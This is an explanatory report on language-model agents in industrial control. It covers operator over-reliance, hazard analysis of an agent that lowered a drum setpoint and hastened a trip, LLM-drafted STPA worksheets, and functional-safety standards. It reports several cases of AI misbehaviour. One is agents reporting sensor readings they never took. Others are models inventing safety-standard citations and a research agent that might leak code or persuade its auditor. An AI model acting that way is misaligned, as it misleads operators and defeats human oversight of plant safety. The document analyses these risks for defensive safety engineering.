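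Experienced operators may do better than these results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies with strong over-reliance used online workers with no stake in the task. Of the seven studies that gave experts a task matching their real work, four found no over-reliance and three found much weaker evidence of it. A veteran on a familiar unit would therefore probably miss fewer than half of all errors.

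The closest tests to a real control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant, in the EU-funded project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems. A probabilistic model identified the fault, and a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, calculated the control setting; neither was generative. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without this help, 47 in all. Those with it reported a lower workload and better awareness of the situation. The study treated the AI's settings as optimal, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have caught a wrong one.

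A larger experiment followed in 2025. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, and analysed the data of 87. The first of four groups had a basic alarm list. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. Compared with the third group, the fourth did as follows:

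| Fault | Significant differences with AI support |
|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, less severe outcomes |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged, but no better outcome |

The AI made no significant difference to the error rate in any of the three. Prioritised alarms reduced errors in the alarm flood, but Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two could look significant by chance. In the first fault, participants with the AI also opened fewer written procedures. Skipping a procedure saves time when the advice is right, but an operator would need the procedure to find out that the advice is wrong.

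### Skill that nobody practises

Vendors present the assistant partly as a substitute for experience. According to Control Global, a new operator without the assistant might spend six months to a year learning from an experienced one. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a newer Honeywell product, tested at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, that is meant to let less experienced operators run a plant as veterans would.

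An operator who has never diagnosed an upset alone will struggle to recognise a wrong diagnosis. The shortage of senior staff also makes it harder to approve advice before it reaches the screen, and their retirement is one of the reasons given for buying the product. The software learns from records of past operator actions, and those records will gradually fill with actions it suggested. All of this is inference, because the simulator sessions lasted at most 18 minutes per fault, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

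The Process Improvement Institute requires companies to maintain a protection layer through practice and to prove the failure probability they claim for it. Operators therefore need some drills with the assistant switched off and others in which it gives wrong advice. To show with 95 percent confidence that they miss no more than one error in ten, a company needs 29 drills with wrong advice in which operators catch every error. If the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time, operators would see 29 wrong recommendations only after about 580 real upsets, so trainers have to plant the errors in a simulator.

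### Approval against the clock

A twelve-minute warning leaves an operator six minutes to notice it, read the advice and check it if the process takes five minutes to respond to a correction and the operator needs one minute to make it. A field operator may need longer than six minutes to walk to a gauge and report back. When the reflux pump failed in the simulated acetone plant, an operator who waited for a plan from GPT-5 nano and its digital twin would typically have had less than five minutes to check it and act.

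Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people accept more bad advice, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. But an operator who has no time to check the advice can't add protection, however sceptical they are. Analysts should therefore use the shortest credible warning time rather than the average, because warnings that average 12 minutes can include some of only three minutes.

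### Advice about isolating a machine

Maintenance is a harder case for approval because the person at risk may not be the person who approves. Before opening a pump, technicians follow a procedure known in US rules as lockout/tagout. They shut off every source of energy that could move the pump or put it under pressure, lock each switch and valve in place, and test that no energy remains. A language model that lists these sources from an old drawing could leave out a feed line that the plant added last year. If the operator approves the list because it looks plausible, a technician could open a pump that is still under pressure. A trip that protects the process would not protect the technician.

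According to an article in the National Law Review, US rules allow AI to watch for missing locks or live equipment, but people must carry out the isolation procedures, training and periodic inspections. Even the permitted use is risky, because a technician may take the absence of a warning as proof that the equipment is safe.

Advice that is good for the process can endanger maintenance workers. Starting a standby pump can keep a plant running, but it could maim someone servicing that pump. A padlock on the right switch prevents the start even if the model recommends it and the operator approves. People who have traced the pipes and cables on site should therefore list the isolation points, and the final test of the isolation should take place at the pump.

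### Showing the evidence

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which factory workers inspected products with the help of a quality score from a non-generative AI model. Workers who also received an explanation of the score performed better.

| | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
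| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The AI alone found 92.9 percent of the defects. Workers who saw only the score found fewer, and adding the explanation just raised their detection rate to match the AI's.

The workers could compare the AI's prediction with the product in front of them, but a plant operator can't see inside a distillation column and often depends on the same sensors as the assistant. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that rich explanations can increase over-reliance even when they are wrong, and that time pressure can make errors harder to spot. Leaving explanations out isn't a solution either. Brian Ashcraft of the chemical company Dow says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that operators switch off an adviser whose conclusions they can't explain.

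Showing operators readings they can check would be safer than showing them a persuasive paragraph. Ordinary software should fetch those readings, since Joo and Kim's agents reported readings they had never taken. The screen should also show uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a non-generative system that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread during ship refuelling and gives operators confidence bounds. A separate emergency shutdown acts automatically if the gas reaches its flammable limit. But the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor data, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

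### A judgement before the advice

Another remedy is to make operators commit to their own diagnosis before the advice appears. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that this can reduce over-reliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, separating the advice from the person's own judgement meant that people rejected or never saw some correct advice, and overall performance stayed the same.

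A control room might gain more. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the rule cuts the share of wrong advice that operators miss from 50 to 20 percent but makes them reject 5 percent of the good advice. Operators would then carry out wrong advice in 1 percent of upsets instead of 2.5 percent, and reject good advice in 4.75 percent. If their own judgement is right nine times in ten, those rejections add wrong actions in only about 0.5 percent of upsets. With poorly trained operators the gain disappears, so the remedy depends on operators' own skill, which the assistant may erode.

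The operator also needs to base the diagnosis on information that doesn't come from the assistant. For the pressure vessel, that could be a reading from a gauge that isn't connected to the assistant. When time is short, the plant can require this check only for actions that are hard to undo.

### Holding back and handing over

The assistant can also withhold advice when it has reason for doubt. In the formaldehyde simulator, Abbas and colleagues showed an exact control setting only if it fell within a range from the separate probabilistic model. Otherwise the operator saw the procedure and the range. They also proposed a model that predicts from the operator's behaviour whether they will cope and, if not, offers to automate part of the response. That hands control to the software when the operator is least able to judge the offer. ADMIT's authority levels can instead require the model to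 pass a problem to someone more senior.

A supervisor called to the screen needs time to understand the problem, so holding back is safe only if the control loops can keep the plant within limits for that long or a safety function will act in time.

Hydrocarbon Processing reports that the agents in Honeywell's newer product act on the operator's behalf. Wherever they do, there would be no operator approval to credit. Companies can prepare by giving approval no credit from the start and keeping a few critical alarms outside the assistant. Each of these alarms would have its own sensor, display and written response, and the assistant would not interpret it. Companies could still claim the factor of ten for an operator's response to such an alarm.

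## Hazard analysis applied to a generative controller

Engineers can prepare an alarm, a gate or an operator's check only for errors that somebody has anticipated. Hazard analysis is meant to find these errors before start-up, and the established methods differ in how well they work for a language-model agent. The leaking drum in the simulated acetone plant is a good test case. Only the drum had failed, but the agent used one permitted command to lower the level setpoint, which cut the time between leak and trip from 36 minutes to 13.

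The harm came through the level loop, which regulates the drum's level by changing how much product leaves it. With the settings Vyas and Mercangöz publish, and leaving aside a slower correction, the loop changes the distillate flow by 12 kmol an hour for every kmol between the level and the setpoint. When the level is 25 kmol and the setpoint is 30, the loop cuts the flow from 73 to about 13 kmol an hour, which helps keep the drum from emptying. If the agent lowers the setpoint to 20, the loop raises the flow towards 133 kmol an hour, as far as the valve allows.

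### Three worksheets for one command

An FMEA team would record that the drum can leak, the level sensor can read high and the valve can stick. If the team also lists the agent as a component, one of its failure modes will be "wrong setpoint", and the team will have to rate its severity. Starting from normal operation, Vyas and Mercangöz changed each loop's setpoint and restored it two hours later, and none of these changes triggered an interlock or a top-priority alarm. A team that relied on such tests would underestimate the severity of a wrong setpoint and rate it as minor. The worksheet would list the leak and the wrong setpoint in separate rows, and no step in the method would assess them in combination.

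HAZOP comes closer to identifying the accident. Applying the guide word "less" to the drum's level, the team would list a leak, poor condensation and a high distillate flow as possible causes, and would trace the high flow to a low setpoint. The leak and the low setpoint would then appear on the same line of the worksheet, but as alternative causes. HAZOP teams often set aside pairs of independent causes as too unlikely to study. These two are not independent, because the agent changed the setpoint in response to the leak.

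In STPA, the analyst starts from the command and looks for conditions in which it would be unsafe. This leads directly to the combination of the command and a leak, provided the analyst thinks of a leak as a possible condition.

| | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A component | A deviation in one part of the plant | A command |
| Question for the team | How can it fail, and what follows? | What could cause it, and what follows? | When would it lead to a hazard? |
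| Entry for this event | Drum leaks, level falls, plant trips | Less level, from a leak or a low setpoint | Agent lowers the setpoint while the drum is losing liquid |
| Left to imagination | That the agent may react to the leak | That one cause can trigger the other | That a leak is a condition worth testing |

This comparison benefits from hindsight. A fair test would give three teams the plant drawings without the simulation results and count what each team found.

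### The four steps of STPA

The first step is to define losses and hazards. For the acetone plant, the losses could be injury, damaged equipment and lost production. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes the STPA handbook, which defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One hazard is a drum level too low for the plant to keep running. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the drum must hold more than 10.59 kmol during operation.

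If the analyst listed only injury and damage as losses, they could call this event safe because the trip worked. The analysis therefore needs a second hazard, which is that the agent places avoidable demands on a safety function.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. For the drum it includes these three controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Setpoints, feed rate, standby pumps, auxiliary operations | Measurements, alarms, trends, a ranked list of likely faults |
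| Level loop | Distillate flow | Measured drum level |
| Low-level safety function | Stops feed, heating, reflux, distillate and other flows | True drum level |

A real plant would also have an operator above the agent. Drawing the structure shows that no instrument directly detects the leak. This is a weakness because the agent has to infer the leak from the falling level and the loop's response.

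The third step is to look for unsafe control actions of each of the four types:

| Type | Example for the drum-level setpoint |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a low setpoint in place when the drum starts to leak |
| Given | The agent lowers the setpoint while the drum is losing liquid |
| Wrong time or order | The agent restores the setpoint only when the drum is almost empty |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a low setpoint, chosen for an earlier fault, after the repair |

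The condition after "while" matters most. When the distillate pump fails, the drum overfills. Once the standby pump is running, a lower setpoint helps to drain it. An analyst who wrote only "agent lowers the setpoint" would have to forbid a useful command.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe two things to examine in any controller. Its control algorithm is the way it makes decisions, and its process model is its internal picture of what it controls. The recorded drum level does not reveal why GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint, so the analyst has to list possible reasons:

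| Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent treats the gap between level and setpoint as the fault, and closes it by moving the setpoint | Reject a lower setpoint while the level is falling |
| The agent has the loop backwards and expects a lower setpoint to keep liquid in the drum | Calculate the change in distillate flow before sending the command |
| The diagnosis blames the condenser | Simulate the plan with each of the likely faults |
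| The level sensor reads too high | Compare it with a second sensor |
| The level has changed since the agent read it | Discard plans based on old readings |

The first two causes are errors in how the agent represents the process. Vyas and Mercangöz had little success correcting such errors by explaining the plant better in their follow-up test on failed scenarios. When the models could use the plant database, between zero and four of 12 runs avoided a stop, depending on what other information they received. Without the database, none of eight did. The groups were small and not matched, but a company could not assume that adding a page about level loops to the prompt had removed the cause. The first safeguard in the table works even if the agent's representation of the process is wrong. It would also block some harmless changes, but this is a minor drawback.

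STPA also covers a correct command that does not achieve its purpose. For example, when the agent raises the setpoint, the loop shuts the distillate valve, but the drum still empties. The analyst would therefore add a requirement that the agent can also reduce the reflux.

### Looking back into development

Several groups have adapted these methods to systems that contain machine learning. One approach extends the analysis from the running system to the model's development. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a version of HAZOP that examines three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. New guide words cover data and settings that are wrong, invalid, incomplete or "perturbed", meaning altered by an attacker. Another, "incapable", covers data that nobody can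 label. HILLS treats problems in development as latent hazards because they do harm only through the finished system.

The test case was an underwater robot that uses a camera and an image-recognition network to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" led to an erratic path. The cause was lost camera data, and one remedy was an acoustic guidance system. At the development level, wrongly labelled pictures led to poor recognition. In the network, unsuitable settings could discard part of the image.

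The case study shows that a team can fill in the worksheets at all three levels, but it doesn't measure how many of these hazards an ordinary HAZOP would have missed. Linking the levels proved difficult. One proposed method connects entries that share a guide word, which works only if the experts happen to choose the same word. The other uses a network of probabilities, but the values in the example are only illustrative.

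Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers and found a similar gap in STPA. Only two of the papers modelled development as well as operation, and none analysed the internal workings of the learning component. Their extension, DeepSTPA, does both. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The additional unsafe actions they found included a developer specifying an incomplete reward, which could train the controller to neglect a secondary goal.

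Qi and colleagues compared their method with another group's earlier STPA of emergency braking. They rated their own as comprehensive at finding hazards and causes and the earlier one as partial, but they also rated their own as high in time and difficulty and the earlier one as low. These ratings are their own judgement, and adding controllers and commands to the diagram will almost always produce more entries. The comparison shows that the added entries took more work, but not that they would prevent accidents.

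A factory that rents a language model can't inspect the model's training data or layers, so it can't do much of this analysis. It can still examine the parts of development it controls, such as the prompt, the plant database, the list of tools and the choice of model version. For the acetone plant, the guide word "incomplete" would quickly lead analysts to ask why the database describes 16 fault modes when the simulator can produce 18.

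### Changing roles and changing models

Rismani and colleagues developed guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) by applying STPA to three systems: one that predicts sepsis in premature babies with linear regression, one that sets insulin doses with reinforcement learning, and one that generates pictures for storyboards. They drew on sources including eight months of regular meetings with the insulin researchers and, for the picture generators, eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. They produced three control diagrams for each system.

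The search for unsafe control actions needed less change than the first step, where the losses included privacy and creativity as well as injury. In the second step, a component's place in the control diagram could depend on how people used it. A sepsis alarm advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alarm in effect controls the doctor. Similarly, an assistant in a control room in effect controls the operators if they have to justify every departure from its advice. An analyst who draws that assistant only as a source of information will not look for unsafe commands from it.

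PHASE also adds a type of causal scenario in which a model's abilities change through retraining, updates or wider use while the safeguards stay the same. For the drum, an update could make the agent more likely to move setpoints. The control diagram would look the same, so the company has to reopen the analysis with each update.

Mylius applied STPA to a general-purpose agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. Mylius started from 18 hazards and examined four unsafe control actions in detail, finding, for instance, that staff might delay a shutdown under commercial pressure, that a memory reset might leave information behind, and that the agent might persuade the person auditing its work. The same problems could arise in a factory, where a shift manager with a late order may be slow to switch an agent off, and a restarted agent may pick up an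 old mistake from the event log.

These findings made explicit several factors that an existing safety argument for the same scenario had left out. That argument was only a sketch, and Mylius doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed them. The paper's strongest evidence that STPA is useful in practice comes from conventional software. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to find defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

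### An opaque algorithm and a finite list of commands

In all these adaptations, nobody can tell from the billions of numbers in a language model's algorithm when it will lower a setpoint. The level loop's control algorithm, by contrast, fits on one line, so an analyst can work out what the loop will do at any level and setpoint. The people Rismani and colleagues consulted about image generators had limited ability to interpret or directly control what the models did, so the analysis concentrated on the development choices, prompts, filters and decisions to publish that people could control.

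The list of commands can also be open-ended. STPA requires the analyst to go through every control action, but an agent's actions depend on its tools. If one tool runs any script that the model writes, a single arrow in the diagram, labelled "run script", represents countless possible actions.

Vyas and Mercangöz avoided this with a restricted command grammar, a fixed list of the commands that the agent may issue. The eight loops give 16 setpoint commands if raising and lowering count separately. There are also two commands for the feed, five for the standby pumps and at least two for auxiliary operations. That makes at least 25, excluding requests to reset interlocks and acknowledge alarms. Each of these 25 can be unsafe in four ways, so the team has 100 entries to consider, which is a few days' work.

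The team can then assume the worst case, that the agent may issue any permitted command at any moment. To find the hazard at the drum, the team has to work out what would happen if the model lowered the setpoint, but not why it would. The model's opacity still matters for the demand rate, because the worksheet doesn't show how often the model will issue a bad command.

The grammar can also limit the damage by narrowing the range of permitted setpoints. Lowering the setpoint from the normal drum level of about 30 kmol to 16, the lowest value permitted, raises the loop's demand by up to 168 kmol an hour. If the range were 28 to 32, the increase could not exceed 24 kmol an hour. The agent would have less freedom to deal with unusual faults, and the team would have to decide whether the agent needs that freedom.

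A plan may contain up to three commands, so twenty-five commands can form about 2,600 different plans, without counting the size of each change or a series of plans over several hours. The agent is also always allowed to do nothing, so no grammar can make it start a standby pump. Adding a tool increases the number of possible plans. A new tool for opening a bypass valve, for example, needs its own entries and can make existing commands unsafe when combined with it.

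### Analyses drafted by a language model

With so many entries, it is tempting to have a language model write them. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples from the STPA handbook, and asked for 50 of each. People familiar with STPA judged the results:

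| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Causal scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks. The list of hazards included some from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios addressed those. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error, which is unrelated to wheel brakes. The judges still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54 percent) were useful. The handbook is also public, so the model may have learned from it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies of older models, which found that at most about half of the output was correct.

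Omissions matter more than wrong entries, which a reviewer can reject in a minute, because an omission may go unnoticed until an accident. The experiment didn't measure omissions in either list, so the 39 useful entries could be nearly all of the brakes' unsafe actions or a small part of them. Omissions could be measured only in an easier task, matching given hazards to given losses. Across 75 possible pairs from five systems, the model missed none of the handbook's links. It also proposed links that weren't in the handbook. These made up half of its links in a radiation therapy example, though at least one of them looks right.

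*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to prevent omissions. The model first lists the controllers and their commands. Ordinary software then creates an empty entry for each combination of command and one of the four types of unsafe action. For each entry, the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies.

They ran this tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. For four of the models, repeat runs with different random settings mostly gave similar totals, so chance explains little of this fourfold difference. Without a complete reference list, nobody can tell how many of the extra 138 are real hazards and how many are repetition. The software creates entries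 only for commands that the model has listed, so if the model omits a command, the worksheet also lacks all four types of unsafe control action for it. If the model left out "change the drum-level setpoint", for example, the finished worksheet would still look complete.

The "not applicable" entries need checking too. In eight cases, one model's answer broke off, and the tool recorded "not applicable" with a note of the problem. A hurried reviewer who counts filled entries could mistake these for safe commands.

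Models can also invent support for an analysis, such as a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations, missing types and overconfidence. With 21 specific rules in the prompt, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10 to 80 percent. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Because the specific rules didn't make every answer fully safe, the tool also uses code to compare cited standards with a reference list.

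Fault trees have received less attention. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) asked three chatbots for a fault tree of a laser distance sensor. ChatGPT's first attempt was an unreadable picture, and only Perplexity's chatbot made good progress towards a tree with proper gates. Current models would draw a far better tree, but even a well-drawn tree can omit a cause of failure.

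### One model as controller and analyst

The worst arrangement is to have the agent's own model write its hazard analysis. If the model wrongly predicts that a lower setpoint keeps liquid in the drum, it may lower the setpoint during a leak and also mark that command "not applicable" in the analysis, with a plausible reason. The analysis would then be least reliable for the agent's most dangerous commands. A judge built on the agent's own model carries the same risk, but errors in a hazard analysis do longer-lasting damage because engineers use the worksheet to choose gates, alarms and trips.

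Comparing the analysis with one from another supplier's model helps to some extent. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues compares analyses from several models and reports where they differ. Its first version reported complete disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. The current version compares words, but for losses, hazards, unsafe actions and constraints its match rate is still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meaning. Reviewers may therefore spend much of their time on differences in wording. Two models can also agree and be wrong, because both can make the same error about level loops.

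The choice of model also affects the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself and searched the results for eight principles of its safe operation, such as logging every model call. The results from two Claude models together included all eight, while those from GPT-4o and its smaller version included three. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the gap suggests that a company shouldn't use a cheaper model for analysis than for control.

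People who know the plant should supply the control structure and the conditions. A model can then draft entries for them to correct, and they should check every "not applicable" against the equipment. If the plant has a simulator, they can also use it to test entries without relying on a model. For the acetone plant, pairing the 25 commands with the ten faults in the benchmark takes only 250 short simulations, and one of them would show the drum emptying faster after the agent lowers the drum's setpoint. The simulations would still miss any fault that isn't built into the simulator.

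## International functional-safety standards for AI

A hazard analysis can identify what a generative controller might do wrong, but not how much evidence a company needs before relying on it. IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it specify this for conventional equipment but give little guidance on AI. The software part of the 2010 edition lists AI fault correction among its design techniques, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a recommendation against it at SIL 2 to 4. A developer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice. The entry doesn't cover a neural network that performs the safety function itself.

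The gap is hard to fill because, for safety software, engineers follow prescribed steps instead of measuring the failure rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, lets a company claim the target failure rate if it meets all the requirements. Those requirements are designed for programs that people write from a specification. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, so its developers can't follow many of the steps as written.

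### Three uses of AI

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidance on this problem, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera model that decides when to stop a press.
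- Conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, such as the trip on a vessel whose feed rate a language model sets.
- AI that helps to design or develop a safety function, such as a language model that drafts the trip's program.

The report covers only protective functions. It has no method for AI that helps designers remove hazards, or for AI that informs users about the hazards that remain.

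### Six levels and three classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition, sets out a classification with two parts. The usage level describes the AI's role. The examples below are illustrations:

| Level | Role of the AI | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera model stops a press |
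| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A model looks for wear in a safety valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A model writes a trip program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions possible | A model checks the wording of a safety specification |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model's setpoints change how often a trip must act |
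| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it | A model writes shift reports from exported data |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the safety of the AI. In class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In class II, they cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify other methods, such as extra verification, to cover the rest. In class III, developers can't identify sufficient methods. A single product can contain components of different classes. The mathematical libraries underneath a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

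Level and class together determine what the developer needs:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus requirements chosen for the case | No sufficient set of methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only before it goes into use. At level D, it may keep learning in operation.

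A large language model probably belongs in class III for most plant tasks, because there is no specification to check it against. For a narrow task with a short list of possible outputs, a developer could argue for class II. The scheme offers no accepted route for a class III model at C but imposes only ordinary requirements at D, so a supplier has a strong incentive to claim D. The report doesn't define in numbers how much separation is "sufficient" for D.

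### Three factory systems in the scheme

A chat interface that sends speed commands to a machine is outside the safety function, but each unsafe command can place a demand on an interlock. TR 5469 gives AI that changes the demand rate as its example of level C. The machine's owner might argue for level D because the safety controller is separate and the model can't write to it. That argument is reasonable for a light curtain, which faces frequent demands anyway, but much less convincing for an overfill trip that rarely has to act. If the model can write to the reset variable, it takes part in the safety function, and the level becomes A1.

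The fault-handling agent in the simulated acetone plant fits level C even more closely, because it prevented some trips and made others happen sooner. As a class III system, it would have no accepted route into a real plant, even if it prevented far more trips than it caused. The owner could put a rule-based gate between the agent and the plant and claim level D. But the setpoint that emptied the reflux drum was within the permitted range, so checking the range would not be enough, and the gate would have to block every command that could hasten a trip. If the company also counted the agent as a layer of protection in its LOPA, the agent would be part of the risk reduction and move to level A1.

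A language model that writes a PLC's safety program is at level B, but whether it is B1 or B2 depends on how the definitions are interpreted. The finished trip acts automatically, which suggests B1. But the running program contains no AI, so B2 fits if the definitions refer to automatic decisions made by AI. The table treats both levels alike, so the class matters more. The model may be class III, but its output is ordinary code that engineers can review, test and check formally. If those checks count as additional methods, the generator could qualify as class II. They should count only if the tests are based on an independent analysis of the plant. A generator that writes only the ordinary control program would be at level C, since a faulty pump program can add demands on the guard-door function.

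### A hydrogen forecaster at level D

In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues published a worked classification of their system for forecasting hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling, which shows how hard it is to draw the boundary between C and D. In the first ten seconds of a leak, a group of small neural networks estimates how fast gas is escaping. A statistical model then predicts the concentration throughout the compartment. The test data came from an open-ended channel 5.8 metres long rather than a ship. The average error in the estimated leak rate was 0.052 grams a second, larger than the smallest leak in the data (0.04 grams a second).

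They place the system at level D because the emergency shutdown doesn't depend on the forecast. But the forecast is meant to help operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary. If it works, it lowers the demand rate on the shutdown, which would put the system at level C. A forecast that wrongly shows the gas clearing could also lead an operator to wait, and so add a demand.

To justify level D, an analyst could design the shutdown for the demand rate expected without any forecast, then show that a bad forecast can't raise that rate. Flehmig and colleagues make the first part easier by keeping the shutdown independent, but they don't calculate how operators' reactions would change the demand rate. Level D would also let them update the model during operation.

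### Three million hours without a failure

Without an accepted method for a class III model, a company might try to measure its failure rate directly. Suppose that the model works continuously in a safety function that must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. If failures come at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be so long that a model exactly at the limit would pass it only 5 percent of the time:

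e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = 3.0 / λ = 3.0 million hours

One machine running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate the required hours, about 3 million. A hundred machines would need almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the total to 4.7 million hours. SIL 3 would take ten times as long.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, compares these limits with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and concludes that AI falls short. The conclusion is right for continuous use, but the figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per decision and the limits are set per hour. A model that makes one safety decision an hour with 99 percent accuracy is wrong about once every 100 hours. If every error is dangerous, that is 10,000 times too often.

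For a function that acts once a year or less, the relevant measure is instead the probability of failure on demand, and 99 percent accuracy corresponds to 0.01, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Such a function is also much easier to test. If it succeeds in 299 demands out of 299, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100 demands, and a team could stage that many demands in a few weeks. Statistical evidence about AI is therefore easiest to collect for rarely used functions. The result still wouldn't give the function a SIL, because the company would also have to meet the software requirements.

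### Which hours count

These calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Suppose that a plant spends 1 percent of its hours starting up, and that the model fails dangerously once in every 1,000 hours of start-up but never at other times:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour

That is ten times the limit, yet a test during steady production would never reveal it, even after three million hours. Testing a hundred machines on the same product has a similar weakness, because their combined hours count for that product but reveal little about the next one. A simulator can easily produce millions of hours, but only with the faults and operator requests that its builders included.

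Someone also has to notice and record the failures. If an interlock catches a dangerous command and nobody records it, that hour will be wrongly logged as failure-free.

### After an update

Test hours count only for the version of the system that was tested. TR 5469 warns that if a model keeps changing in service, its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. If a supplier replaced its model every six months, a company would need 684 machines running from the first day to collect three million test hours before the next version arrived.

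Engineers can sometimes reuse evidence for conventional software through an argument called "proven in use". According to Flehmig and colleagues, this requires documented conditions of use, a record of sufficiently few dangerous failures with an effective reporting system, and an analysis showing that any differences between past and future use introduce no dangerous faults. An engineer can trace which functions in an ordinary program depend on a changed line, but a new sentence in a prompt can affect any of a language model's answers, and a new version of the model can change billions of parameters at once. Flehmig and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the argument can be applied directly to AI.

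High confidence in an update isn't enough. Suppose that engineers are 99 percent sure that a new version is as safe as the old one, but think that otherwise it would fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour

This small doubt alone accounts for the entire allowance of one failure in a million hours. The old evidence can still be useful if the company adds a shorter test. Ruling out a failure rate as high as one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or less than two weeks on 100 machines. This test would catch a large deterioration but could miss a smaller one, so the company would still need to explain why a small one is unlikely.

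### What is in force and what is still a draft

In early December 2026, the main documents stood as follows:

| Document | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition (2010) | International standard | Published and current |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Draft international standard | Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Technical report, without requirements | Published |
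| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft technical specification | Committee draft |

IEC (2026) gives the voting date for Part 1 of the third edition, and the software part has the same date. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* also gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the new edition appears, engineers have to work to the 2010 edition, and a supplier that advertises compliance with the new edition is referring to a draft.

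The February 2025 draft of Part 1 adopts the three classes. It applies directly to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. For class III, a note says only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The final wording may differ.

Several other changes aren't specific to AI but would affect the systems in a smart factory. IEC reports that the new software part adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. The part also has a new annex on offline tools. In IEC's 2025 draft, this annex classifies each tool by how the project uses it.

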